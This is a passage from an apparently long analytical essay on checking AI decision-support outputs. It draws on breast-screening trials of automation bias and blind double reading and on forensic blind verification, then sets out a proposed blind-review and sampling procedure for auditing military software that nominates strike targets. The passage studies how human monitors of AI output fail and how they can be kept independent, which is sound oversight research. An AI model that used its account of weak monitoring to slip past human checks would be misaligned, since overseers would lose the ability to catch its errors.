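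Because blinding produces more disagreements, its value depends heavily on how well a programme settles them. The Dutch researchers tested this by asking a third radiologist to arbitrate the disagreements retrospectively. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, arbitrating every disagreement would have given the blinded months a call-back rate of 2.2% and a sensitivity of 76%, the same sensitivity as in the unblinded months without arbitration. The third reader would have prevented many unnecessary call-backs, but would also have dismissed enough real cancers to erase the gain in sensitivity from blinding.

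Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues got better results with a narrower rule in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* (2015). They considered arbitration only where one reader had reported a finding of low suspicion and the other had reported nothing that needed a call-back. In the blinded months, this would have cut call-backs from 3.4% to 2.8%, while sensitivity would have fallen from 83.2% to 81.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The unblinded months also had a call-back rate of 2.8%, but their sensitivity was 76.0%. On these figures, blinding with selective arbitration would have found more of the cancers at the same call-back rate. The result is a projection, because the third reader was judging old cases and no woman's care depended on the answer.

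Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in routine screening in Norway whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. In 23% of the cancers that screening found, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the woman, so a programme that acted only when both agreed would have missed those cancers.

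The Norwegian radiologists discussed every case that either of them had flagged. They dismissed about three-quarters of the cases on which they had disagreed, or 27,008 cases. Of the women in those cases, 340 were diagnosed with cancer before or at the next screening round. Calling back all 27,008 would have raised the call-back rate from 4.1% to about 9.6%, with about 79 extra call-backs for each of the 340 cancers. Some of those cancers might still have been missed, because the later tumour was not always what had worried the radiologist who flagged the case.

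The researchers could count these cases because the Norwegian registry keeps each radiologist's original score as well as the consensus decision. If it had kept only the decision, the records of the 340 women would have looked the same as those of women whom both radiologists had cleared.

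## Breast screening with AI: readers who see its output and readers who do not

Screening programmes that adopt AI can show its output to the radiologist or hide it, as they already could with a colleague's opinion. Researchers have studied both arrangements, using the same kinds of follow-up to find out which women had cancer. Their results bear directly on premise 2, that a person who has seen the machine's output can't serve as an independent check on it. In one large trial, women did at least as well when radiologists used the AI while reading.

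### Reading with a wrong output in view

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on automation bias in breast screening. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

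| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The figures may also exaggerate the danger to patients, since a grade one step off counts as wrong even if the woman would have been called back anyway. And they compare different mammograms, so they do not show how the radiologists would have graded the 12 difficult ones without a suggestion.

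*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings made with and without AI. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial product that marks suspicious regions and scores each out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the product had missed the cancer and 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

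On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they worked unaided to 39% when they could see the AI's output. A typical reader therefore found five or six of these cancers instead of ten. This result is very relevant to testing a machine because it measures how many of the machine's misses a person catches.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded a small change in how the readers searched those images, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. That change seems too small to explain such a large drop. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and judged it less suspicious because the software had not marked it.

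The result for the 14 false alarms is harder to interpret, because the readers did better with the AI. Their median specificity (the share of healthy women they cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something harmless without the AI. Only two did with it, although the software had placed three marks of its own. The highest of these scored only 35%, so the low scores may have reassured the readers.

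A simpler explanation is that the readers flagged less in the second round, which always came after the unaided one. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity regardless of what the AI displayed. However, according to a passage from the paper in Hall's (2026) *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which counts against this explanation. The size of the effect is still uncertain because the study covered only ten readers, 14 missed cancers and one product.

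Other experiments have found that radiologists do better when they can see the AI's output. In one described by RSNA (2025), the North American radiology society, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with the software's help. The two results are compatible. Suppose an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers. A reader working without it might find 75 of those 90 and seven of the ten it missed, or 82 in all. With the AI's output, the same reader might find 85 of the 90 but only four of the ten, or 89 in all. Seeing the output would then be better for the women, but it would make the reader less likely to catch cancers the AI missed.

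### Correcting a machine more readily than a colleague

A Strasbourg study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), found what looks like the opposite of automation bias. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second reader always saw a first opinion, which came at random from a commercial AI or from one of five radiologists. A second random draw decided whether the second reader was told the source.

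The researchers estimate that the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Second readers corrected an AI error in 19.1% of readings when they knew it came from an AI, compared with 13.6% when the AI's identity was hidden.

The first of these findings may reflect the AI's errors as much as the radiologists' attitudes. The AI produced more false alarms than the human first readers, and some were easy to dismiss. Second readers rejected 63% of its marks on benign macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits, but only 21% of its marks on benign masses. The effect of disclosure is firmer evidence, because those who were told were chosen at random.

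According to the published counts, the second readers, who judged each breast separately, corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors across all the readings. Of these corrections, 193 removed a false alarm. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in only 20 of 52 readings, or 38%. The figure in the eye-tracking study was 39%, but the two groups of cases are too different for the match to mean much. In both studies, people could examine and reject a wrong flag, but they had nothing to examine when a flag was missing. For a force whose software nominates targets, the equivalent of a missing flag is a building that the software should have flagged but didn't.

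Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 correct flags from the AI, while they dismissed none from their human colleagues. Overall, the final decision was right in 80.8% of readings that began with the AI and 85.0% of those that began with a person. The difference was mainly due to the AI's extra false alarms.

In the Strasbourg experiment, the second reader always saw a first opinion. The experiment can show that radiologists treat a machine differently from a colleague, but it can't show how many errors they would have caught on their own. A reader who corrects more of the AI's errors than a colleague's may still correct fewer than a reader who saw no first opinion would.

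### Hiding the output until the decision is final

A Scottish study called GEMINI found a way to hide the AI's output without depriving any woman of its benefit. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran it during routine screening in and around Aberdeen in 2023. It covered 10,889 women and worked in four steps:

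1. Two people read each woman's mammograms, and a third settled any disagreement. The AI analysed the same images, but none of the three could see its opinion.
2. Once the routine decision was final, the researchers compared it with the AI's. In 1,345 cases, the AI would have called the woman back and the routine decision had not.
3. For those women only, two or three senior readers looked again, this time with the AI's marks in front of them. Most of these extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds.
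4. The senior readers called back 55 of the women, and 11 of them had cancer.

Routine reading had already found 106 cancers, so the 11 found by the extra step added about 10%. Seven of the 11 were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade. In four of the 11 cases, the readers had already sent the woman to arbitration and cleared her.

Because each side had answered before learning the other's answer, the researchers could sort the women by both. The published rates imply roughly this split:

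| | Routine reading called her back | Routine reading did not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI would call her back** | about 245 | 1,345 |
| **AI would not** | about 240 | about 9,060 |

The 1,345 women in the top right provide a check on the human readers, because any cancer among them is one that routine reading missed. Further tests on the 240 or so women in the bottom left could reveal cancers that the AI missed, so that group provides a check on the AI. If the readers had seen the AI's output from the start, some women would have moved from one group to another, and nobody could have known which ones. The 11 cancers might have been recorded as ones the readers found without help.

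Because both sets of answers were on file, de Vries and colleagues could also calculate what would have happened under 17 different ways of using the AI, most of which they never ran. In their preferred version, the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman is clear, and the senior review still follows. This would still have found the 11 extra cancers while cutting the number of human readings by up to 31%. The calculation assumes that people would read the same way under the new arrangement, but the evidence on automation bias gives some reason to doubt this.

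GEMINI also has limitations. The senior reviewers knew that the AI had flagged every case they saw, so their decisions were not blind, and they may have dismissed some real cancers. The ordinary readers knew that a study was under way, which may have made them more careful. The most important limitation is that the 9,060 women whom both the AI and the ordinary readers cleared had no further tests. Some will have had cancer, but the researchers did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to show how many.

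A German study gives an idea of how large that last group might be. In Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results, and a consensus meeting then reviewed every case that a reader or the AI had flagged. The programme found 115 cancers: 92 that both the people and the AI had flagged, 13 that only the people had, and ten that only the AI had. If their errors were independent, the expected number that both missed would be

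(found only by people × found only by AI) / found by both = (13 × 10) / 92 ≈ 1.4

The true number is probably much higher. German double reading caught about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016, according to figures that Lehnen and colleagues cite. At that rate, 105 cancers found by double reading would imply about 150 in total, including more than 30 that both the readers and the AI missed. Some of those would be fast-growing tumours that were not yet visible. Even so, blind readers and software probably overlook many of the same cancers, as two blind radiologists do.

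The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a lower-risk type, while the 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which are among the most aggressive. The researchers could see this pattern only because the radiologists had made their decisions before seeing the AI's output.

### Correct flags that panels overruled

Even when the first readers don't see the AI's output, their disagreements with it still have to be resolved. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested what happens in these cases, using past screens from 45,602 women at two London centres. The researchers kept both original readers' decisions in one arm and replaced the second reader with Google's AI in the other. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms.

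The AI arm was noninferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a preset margin of five percentage points. Its sensitivity was 49.2%, against 48.0% in the human arm, and its specificity was 96.8%, against 96.5%. The sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that no reader could have been expected to see.

Those later cancers are where the AI had looked most promising. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged twice as many of the interval cancers as the human arm. Arbitration removed most of the advantage:

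| Share of cancers flagged | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after | Human arm, before | Human arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Cancers found at the next screening round | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

The panels overruled 93 of the AI's correct flags, 80 of them for cancers that were found only after the original screen. They also overruled 2,307 flags on women who did not have cancer, so only about one in 26 of the flags they rejected was correct. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumour's position, the AI had marked the wrong place, and a radiologist who examined the mark would have found nothing there. The panels could also often compare the images with earlier ones, which the AI did not use. It would therefore be unfair to attribute the 93 errors to prejudice against machines.

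Judging by the percentages, the panels also dismissed most of the interval cancers flagged in the human arm, about 13 of 21 (62%), compared with about 32 of 44 (73%) in the AI arm. The gap might reflect some aversion to the AI, but the study can't isolate that effect because the panels always knew which marks were the AI's. In Strasbourg, where the researchers hid the source half the time, second readers dismissed seven correct AI flags when they knew the source and six when they did not. These numbers are tiny, but they give no sign that the AI label was the main reason for the dismissals.

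If the researchers had used the panels' decisions as the reference standard, they would have scored all 93 correct flags as false alarms. They avoided this by waiting more than three years to find out who had cancer.

The AI also halved the number of ordinary readings on the cases it could process, but it increased arbitrations. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The other centre already sent every flagged case to a panel, so its arbitrations rose by only 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. If one arbitration takes as long as five readings, as the researchers assumed, total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

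### The Swedish trial in which readers saw the AI

The strongest evidence against hiding the output comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms by risk, sending some to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. About 90% of the screens went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every screen without AI.

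Despite more machine influence and fewer human readers, the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the control group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, or about 82 cancers against 93. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just within the 20% limit the researchers had set for calling the AI noninferior. Sensitivity was clearly higher with the AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI group also needed 44% less screen reading.

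This trial is better evidence about patients than any of the laboratory studies because it used random assignment, real decisions and an outcome that did not depend on a radiologist's opinion. Its results make it hard to argue that showing radiologists an AI's output does more harm than good, at least with this software and this way of sorting cases. Automation bias may still have delayed diagnosis for some women, but if so, the cancers that the AI helped to find made up for it.

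A military planner could reasonably draw the same conclusion about decision-support systems. If people do better when they see the output, a force should show it to them and use its analysts' time for other work.

MASAI could measure how well radiologists and software work together only because it had a control group of 52,872 women whose mammograms were read without AI. Without that group, nobody would know whether 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women was a good result. The trial therefore supports using AI openly in most cases, but it also illustrates why someone must keep making decisions without it, since a programme that adopts AI for every woman no longer has a control group.

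### What could replace the control group

The loss matters more because an AI that worked well in a trial can't be relied on to keep doing so. Changes to mammography machines affect the software. The GEMINI team paused upgrades for this reason, but the AI still flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same service. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update.

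The easiest substitute is to compare results before and after adoption. In Denmark, cancers found at screening rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, an increase of 17%. But in Aberdeen, routine double reading without AI found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 in the earlier study and 9.7 during GEMINI, an increase of 21%. De Vries and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including longer gaps between screens after the pandemic. In a before-and-after comparison, a change of this kind could easily be mistaken for an effect of the software, or could hide a decline in the software's performance.

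Another approach is to compare women whose radiologists used the AI with women whose radiologists did not, over the same period. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women did this and found detection rates of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. But the women were not randomly assigned to the groups, so confounding is possible. The comparison also becomes impossible once every radiologist uses the software.

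Interval cancers are a better safeguard, because they come to light whatever the radiologist and the AI concluded. But they take time to appear, so a programme might wait two or three years to learn that an update had gone wrong. They are also rare, and MASAI's 82 and 93 cases show that even very large groups can produce too few to settle much. Targeting has no good equivalent for revealing targets that nobody nominated.

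Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its population. The test is quick enough to repeat after every update, but the set is hard to keep fresh. New cases would come from women whose radiologists had used the AI. If the AI had led a radiologist to overlook a cancer, the set would count that breast as healthy until symptoms appeared.

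A programme could also keep a small control group permanently, but its results would be imprecise. If the programme read 10,000 women's mammograms a year without AI, it would find about 50 cancers at the rate in MASAI's control group. Chance alone could easily move that figure by 14 in either direction, so the programme might not notice for years if the AI became a fifth less useful.

GEMINI's arrangement yields more information from the same number of women, because people and software both assess every case and testers can concentrate on those where the two disagree. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a proposal for a lighter version, in which radiologists would record their own opinion before seeing the software's output.

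The arrangements differ in how many blind human opinions they retain and in how much work they save:

| Arrangement | Human opinions formed without AI | Effect on human work |
|---|---|---|
| AI consulted after the routine decision (GEMINI, as run) | Two readers and any arbiter | 6% more readings |
| AI as third reader (Germany) | Two readers | 61% more cases for the consensus meeting |
| AI as second reader (London) | One reader | 36% to 44% less reading time |
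| AI sorts cases and assists readers (MASAI) | None in the AI group | 44% less screen reading |

The London arrangement may be the most attractive compromise. It saves nearly as much work as MASAI's, yet every woman has one human reading that the AI did not influence, provided the programme hides the output from the first reader and stores that reader's original answer. One reader is a weaker check than two, and a single blind reading can't show what double reading would have found. But the blind reading would give the programme a continuous record of where people and software disagree, at no cost beyond the readings it already pays for.

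Britain has not yet made this choice. Its EDITH trial of AI in breast screening is due to begin recruiting patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*. The college welcomed the trial but warned that the software would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The shortage of radiologists will make it tempting to give up the unaided readings first.

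## Blind double review of machine nominations

Under the London screening arrangement, every case received one human reading that the AI had not influenced. Blind double review would do something similar for a sample of a machine's nominations, using two people. The procedure below is only a design, based on methods that fingerprint laboratories and courts already use to check the work of people and computers.

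The closest reported practice to blind double review is Israeli. According to sources quoted by the news site Ynetnews, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that the system was 90% accurate, and the army then approved its extensive use. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully verify such reports without access to the systems. If the account is right, the random sampling was sound. But the sources speak of confirming the predictions, which suggests that the checkers could see them. If so, the 90% figure may be too high.

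### The procedure

Suppose the software that flagged the warehouse makes 10,000 nominations in three months. A coordinator who has no part in choosing targets would run the review as follows:

1. A computer picks 300 of the nominations at random, including any that officers have since turned down. A sample of approved nominations alone would leave out the mistakes that people had already caught.
2. The coordinator removes everything the software added to each file: the confidence score, the rank, the box around the building, highlighted phrases and machine-written summaries. The original imagery, intercepts and reports remain, as they stood when the software made the nomination.
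3. Two analysts who have never worked on the case receive the file separately, and neither knows who the other is.
4. Each answers a fixed question, such as whether the building stored ammunition for the enemy on that date, with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Each adds a short reason, and the coordinator locks the answers.
5. If the two disagree, a third analyst or a panel arbitrates, still without seeing the machine's output.
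6. Only then does the coordinator compare the settled answers with the machine's. The original answers stay on file, because arbiters can be wrong too, as they were in breast screening.

The fixed question should be only about what the building is, not the other matters that target validation covers. If a reviewer objects to a strike because families have moved in next door, the software has not misidentified anything. Reviewers should record such objections separately.

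The review need not delay strikes, since analysts can judge a file after the force has acted on it. But analysts will reject some targets that have not yet been struck, and the coordinator needs a way to tell the commander about those rejections at once. Letting a strike on a bakery's depot go ahead to avoid compromising the test would be indefensible.

Fingerprint examination provides a precedent for blind review. In 2004 a computer search gave the FBI the prints of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as a possible match for a print found after the Madrid train bombings. The examiner had marked seven features in the Madrid print before the search, and reinterpreted five of them after seeing Mayfield's, according to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). Mayfield spent 14 days in custody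 before the FBI withdrew the identification. The FBI later adopted blind verification for certain cases, including those that depend on a single identification. SWGFAST's *Standard for the Application of Blind Verification of Friction Ridge Examinations* (2012), written by a US working group, describes a procedure similar to the one above. A coordinator chooses a second examiner, who receives unmarked images and does not know the first conclusion. A laboratory may select cases at random, for example 10% of them. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that when a first examiner wrongly rules out a match, an independent second examination would contradict that conclusion in 81% of cases and repeat the error in the other 19%. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), from a US forensic standards body, reports that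 nobody has published a complete, well-designed study of whether blind verification is more accurate than open verification, and describes blind verification as costly to run.

### Hiding where each case came from

The procedure still reveals the software's answer, because reviewers who know that every file is a machine nomination will expect to find a valid target.

A 2023 test of firearms examiners suggests how much harm expecting a match can do. About 280 examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. Leaving aside one very easy comparison, they wrongly declared a match 19% of the time. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that some participants had assumed there must be a match. Scurich and Albright also criticise the US ballistics database, which sends examiners computer-generated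 leads with a notice that the lead "must be confirmed" under a microscope.

The coordinator can fix the leak by mixing the machine nominations with other files and hiding the source of every file. Suppose the mixed pile contains 300 machine nominations, 100 nominations that people made without the software, and 200 buildings that nobody nominated but that look like plausible targets. If 90% of the first group, 80% of the second and 5% of the third are valid targets, the pile holds 360 valid targets among 600 files. Before opening a file, a reviewer could then put the chance of a valid target at 60%, instead of 90% in the unmixed pile. More importantly, the reviewer would no longer know what the software had concluded about any given building.

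US courts have ordered this kind of mixing in large lawsuits, where each side must hand over relevant documents and often uses software to find them. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required parties that used such software to combine 500 documents their review had accepted, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer familiar with the case then had to judge all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The Eastern District of Virginia set similar rules in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), with 300 accepted documents and up to 2,500 rejected ones.

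The ratio of nominated to unnominated buildings also affects the result. In *You shall not pass*, a study of how well people detect fake IDs, participants made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when the split was only 80 to 20. In a pile of only machine nominations, the rare files are the machine's mistakes, so reviewers would be prone to miss them and the measured false-nomination rate would be too low. Adding too many unnominated buildings could instead lead reviewers to reject sound nominations. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* cites research in which people overlooked more true matches when matches were scarce. A roughly even mix seems safest, but it is untested on targeting staff.

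Reviewers should also see one building's file at a time. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had students compare a crime-scene print either with a suspect's print alone or with a line-up that added three prints known not to match. The line-up reduced false matches to innocent suspects from 35.7% to 13.2%, but it also reduced correct matches from 67.7% to 38.5%, largely because many students chose one of the added prints. Reviewers who judge each building separately don't have to choose between buildings.

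A Houston crime laboratory's experience suggests that the source of a nomination can be hidden from reviewers. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe how quality staff added 973 invented cases to the laboratory's ordinary work between 2015 and 2018, copying police packaging and paperwork. Analysts identified only 51 of them as tests. A targeting coordinator could check whether the source is hidden by asking reviewers, after they have locked each answer, to guess whether the software nominated the building. If half the files are machine nominations and the guesses are right much more than half the time, something is still revealing the source.

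### Evidence that the software selected

Removing the software's additions works when they are laid over the evidence, like a box drawn on a photograph, but not when the software chose which evidence to include. Suppose the warehouse file contains three phone calls that the software picked out of 4,000 and translated. The coordinator can delete the summary, but the reviewer still sees only those three calls. If one of the other 3,997 was a baker ordering flour, neither reviewer will hear it. A fingerprint laboratory rarely has this problem because it can give the second examiner two unmarked, unenhanced images, as OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019) advises, and those images are all the evidence to be compared.

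One remedy is to have someone who does not know the software's conclusion rebuild the file by searching the original calls, images and reports for that place and date. This takes time, and the person may overlook something the software found. A quicker remedy is to give reviewers only material collected before the software flagged the building, although they will then probably answer "cannot tell" more often.

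Neither remedy helps with some nominations. If software marks a person as a combatant because of a pattern across millions of phone records, no analyst can reach an independent view by reading the records. The coordinator should set such files aside and report how many there are. Suppose 60 of the 300 nominations are of this kind, and the reviewers reject 24 of the other 240. The false-nomination rate is 10% among the files that people could judge. For the whole sample, it could be as low as 8%, if all 60 are sound, or as high as 28%, if none are. If the coordinator dropped the 60 files without reporting them, readers would see only the 10% and not this range.

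### Hiding less

A force that found the full procedure too demanding could hide only part of the machine's output. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) proposes showing analysts the software's recommendation but hiding its confidence score until they have recorded a judgment. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, wants to prevent anchoring, in which people's judgments shift towards a number they saw early. Talbert also recommends that whoever authorises a strike first state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria. Talbert concedes that such measures have drawbacks and will not suit defensive decisions made in seconds.

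The evidence on hiding scores is mixed. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a photograph of a criminal with three faces that a computer had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the faces scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the top score most similar, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale against 3.6 and 3.2 for the others, but they were about equally likely to pick each of the three as the criminal. The participants were not trained examiners and all three scores were high, so a bigger gap between scores might still sway an analyst's decision.

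Stewart and Kukucka also describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the list of candidates from a fingerprint database. Examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top, so its apparent ranking by the machine influenced them. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that one fingerprint unit was considering removing the score and shuffling the list.

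Under Talbert's proposal, the analyst still sees which building the software recommends, so the analyst's answers are not independent of the recommendation and can't give a trustworthy false-nomination rate. But analysts answer without knowing the confidence score, so their answers could test it. If they rejected 4% of the high-scoring nominations and 25% of the low-scoring ones, the score would appear informative. If they rejected 10% of each, the score probably would not be informative.

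Talbert is more worried that software determines which options reach a commander at all, which is the "triage trap" of the title. Hiding the score would not solve this problem. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when systems must show competing explanations, alternative targets or their uncertainty.

Letting the second analyst see the first one's answer would also save effort, but it may make the second analyst less likely to disagree. In the only study of this effect on firearms examiners that Scurich and Albright know of, the odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher when that examiner did not know the first conclusion. The study used real cases whose true answers were unknown, so some of the extra disagreements may have been new mistakes. Using a single blind analyst would probably be a better way to save effort than using two who confer, though nobody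 would then catch that analyst's mistakes, and the review would count them as machine errors.

### What a sample can show

Suppose both reviewers reject the same 20 of the 300 machine nominations and disagree on another 25, of which the arbiter rejects 10. That makes 30 rejections in 300, or an estimated false-nomination rate of 10%. The calculation excludes the other files in the mix.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples, runs from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 700 to 1,400 bad nominations among the 10,000. The interval accounts for random variation between samples but not for reviewers' mistakes.

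It also assumes that every file has a settled answer. In the 2023 firearms test, nearly half the answers on the three harder bullets were "inconclusive", and leaving them out would raise the share of false matches from 19% to more than a third. If the arbiter could not settle a further 30 of the 300 nominations, the false-nomination rate could be from 10% to 20%. The force should decide how to count such files before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose whichever method gives the lower rate.

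If the reviewers reject none of the 300, the rate may still not be zero. When the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 are sound is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

The probability of a perfect result falls to 5% when the false-nomination rate, *p*, is about 1%. A perfect result would therefore be consistent with a rate of about 1%, or 100 bad nominations in 10,000. The upper limit on the rate is approximately three divided by the sample size.

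The sample a force needs depends mainly on how precise an answer it wants. For an expected rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the approximate size is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The total number of nominations does not appear in the formula. It matters only through a correction that reduces *n* when the sample is a large part of the total. For an expected rate of 10%, the corrected sizes are:

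| Total nominations | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 122 | 278 | 776 |
| 10,000 | 136 | 370 | 2,569 |
| 100,000 | 138 | 383 | 3,342 |

When the number of nominations grows a hundredfold, the sample needed for a three-point margin of error grows by only 38%. The review therefore takes relatively little work for software that produces many nominations, since a sample of 383 files is 0.4% of 100,000. Narrowing the margin to one point at that total makes the sample nearly nine times as large.

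An overall error rate can hide a high error rate on a rare type of target. Suppose mobile missile launchers make up 2% of the nominations and the software is wrong about half of them. These errors add only one percentage point to the overall rate. A random sample of 300 nominations would contain about six launchers, and if three were wrong, the interval for the launcher error rate would run from about 19% to 81%. A separate sample of 100 launchers with 50 wrong would narrow it to between 40% and 60%.

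The coordinator must then weight each type's error rate by its share of all nominations. If 27 of 300 ordinary nominations and 50 of 100 launcher nominations are wrong, pooling the two samples gives 77 errors in 400, or 19%. But if launchers make up only 2% of all nominations, the correct overall rate is 0.98 × 9% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 9.8%. A new type of target also needs its own sample, and if there are only 40 nominations of that type, the reviewers should judge all of them. A new sample is also needed after a major software update, because the old one comes from a system the force no longer uses.

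The review can't estimate the software's miss rate, however large the sample. The coordinator chose the buildings that nobody nominated because they looked plausible, so they don't represent everything the software did not nominate. If reviewers find a valid target among them, that shows only that the software missed that particular target.

The courts estimate misses using random samples of rejected documents. Suppose a search accepts 10,000 documents and rejects 100,000, and a blind check finds that 90% of the accepted ones and 2% of the rejected ones are relevant. The search would have found about 9,000 relevant documents and missed about 2,000, a miss rate of 18%. Both court orders treat a miss rate of around 20% to 30% as consistent with a good search, depending on what it missed.

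This works because the parties have a complete list of documents and a fair number of the rejected ones are relevant. Valid targets are much rarer among buildings, and many targets move. In the earlier example of a province with 160 valid targets, the software missed 80. If the province has 200,000 buildings, a random sample of 2,000 that the software passed over would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 80. If reviewers found no valid targets in the sample, the software could still have missed as many as 300, and its miss rate could be anything from zero to nearly 80%.

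## Target nominations that begin with people

However carefully analysts review a machine's nominations, they learn only about what is on its list. The list doesn't show them a fuel dump that the software passed over, or the option of following a nominated warehouse's lorries to their next stop instead of bombing the building. To find what the list leaves out, people have to search the same ground without the software.

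The procedure below is only a design. Its arithmetic comes from wildlife counts and censuses, whose organisers have long had to estimate how many animals or residents they missed.

### Options that disappear before anyone sees them

Talbert distinguishes two ways software can mislead a commander. In automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the alternatives, so the commander sees only one target to approve.

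Talbert's example of the first problem is from 2003, when Patriot missile crews trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them. This contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

A training exercise that Talbert took part in illustrates the second. Software was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with their head lowered. The software ranked that camera's feed below better matches from elsewhere. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk, but had a reason to look only because another sensor had indicated that the person might have left the building.

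Scepticism gives commanders some protection against automation bias, but they can't be sceptical about a target the software never showed them. Talbert proposes requiring systems to show alternatives, which would help if the software had ranked a target second or third, but not if it had failed to detect the target.

Even before machines recommended targets, commanders never saw most of the options, because analysts chose which folders to open and what to pass on. But analysts have different habits, so one may notice what another ignores. A single program applies the same filter to every district, which probably makes its omissions more consistent and easier for an enemy to exploit.

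### A search with the software off

Suppose a force wants to know what its software is missing in one province. A coordinator could run the test in five steps:

1. A computer picks a number of small areas, or a number of days, at random. Commanders would tend to pick places where they already expected to find something.
2. The software goes on working for everyone else, but a small cell of analysts can't see its output. The cell receives the raw imagery, intercepts and reports for those areas, along with the commander's objectives, so that it looks for the same kinds of target.
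3. The cell writes its own list of nominations, with a location and a short reason for each. The coordinator locks this list and the machine's list for the same areas and dates before anyone compares them.
4. The coordinator matches the two lists under rules fixed in advance, such as how close two locations must be to count as one target.
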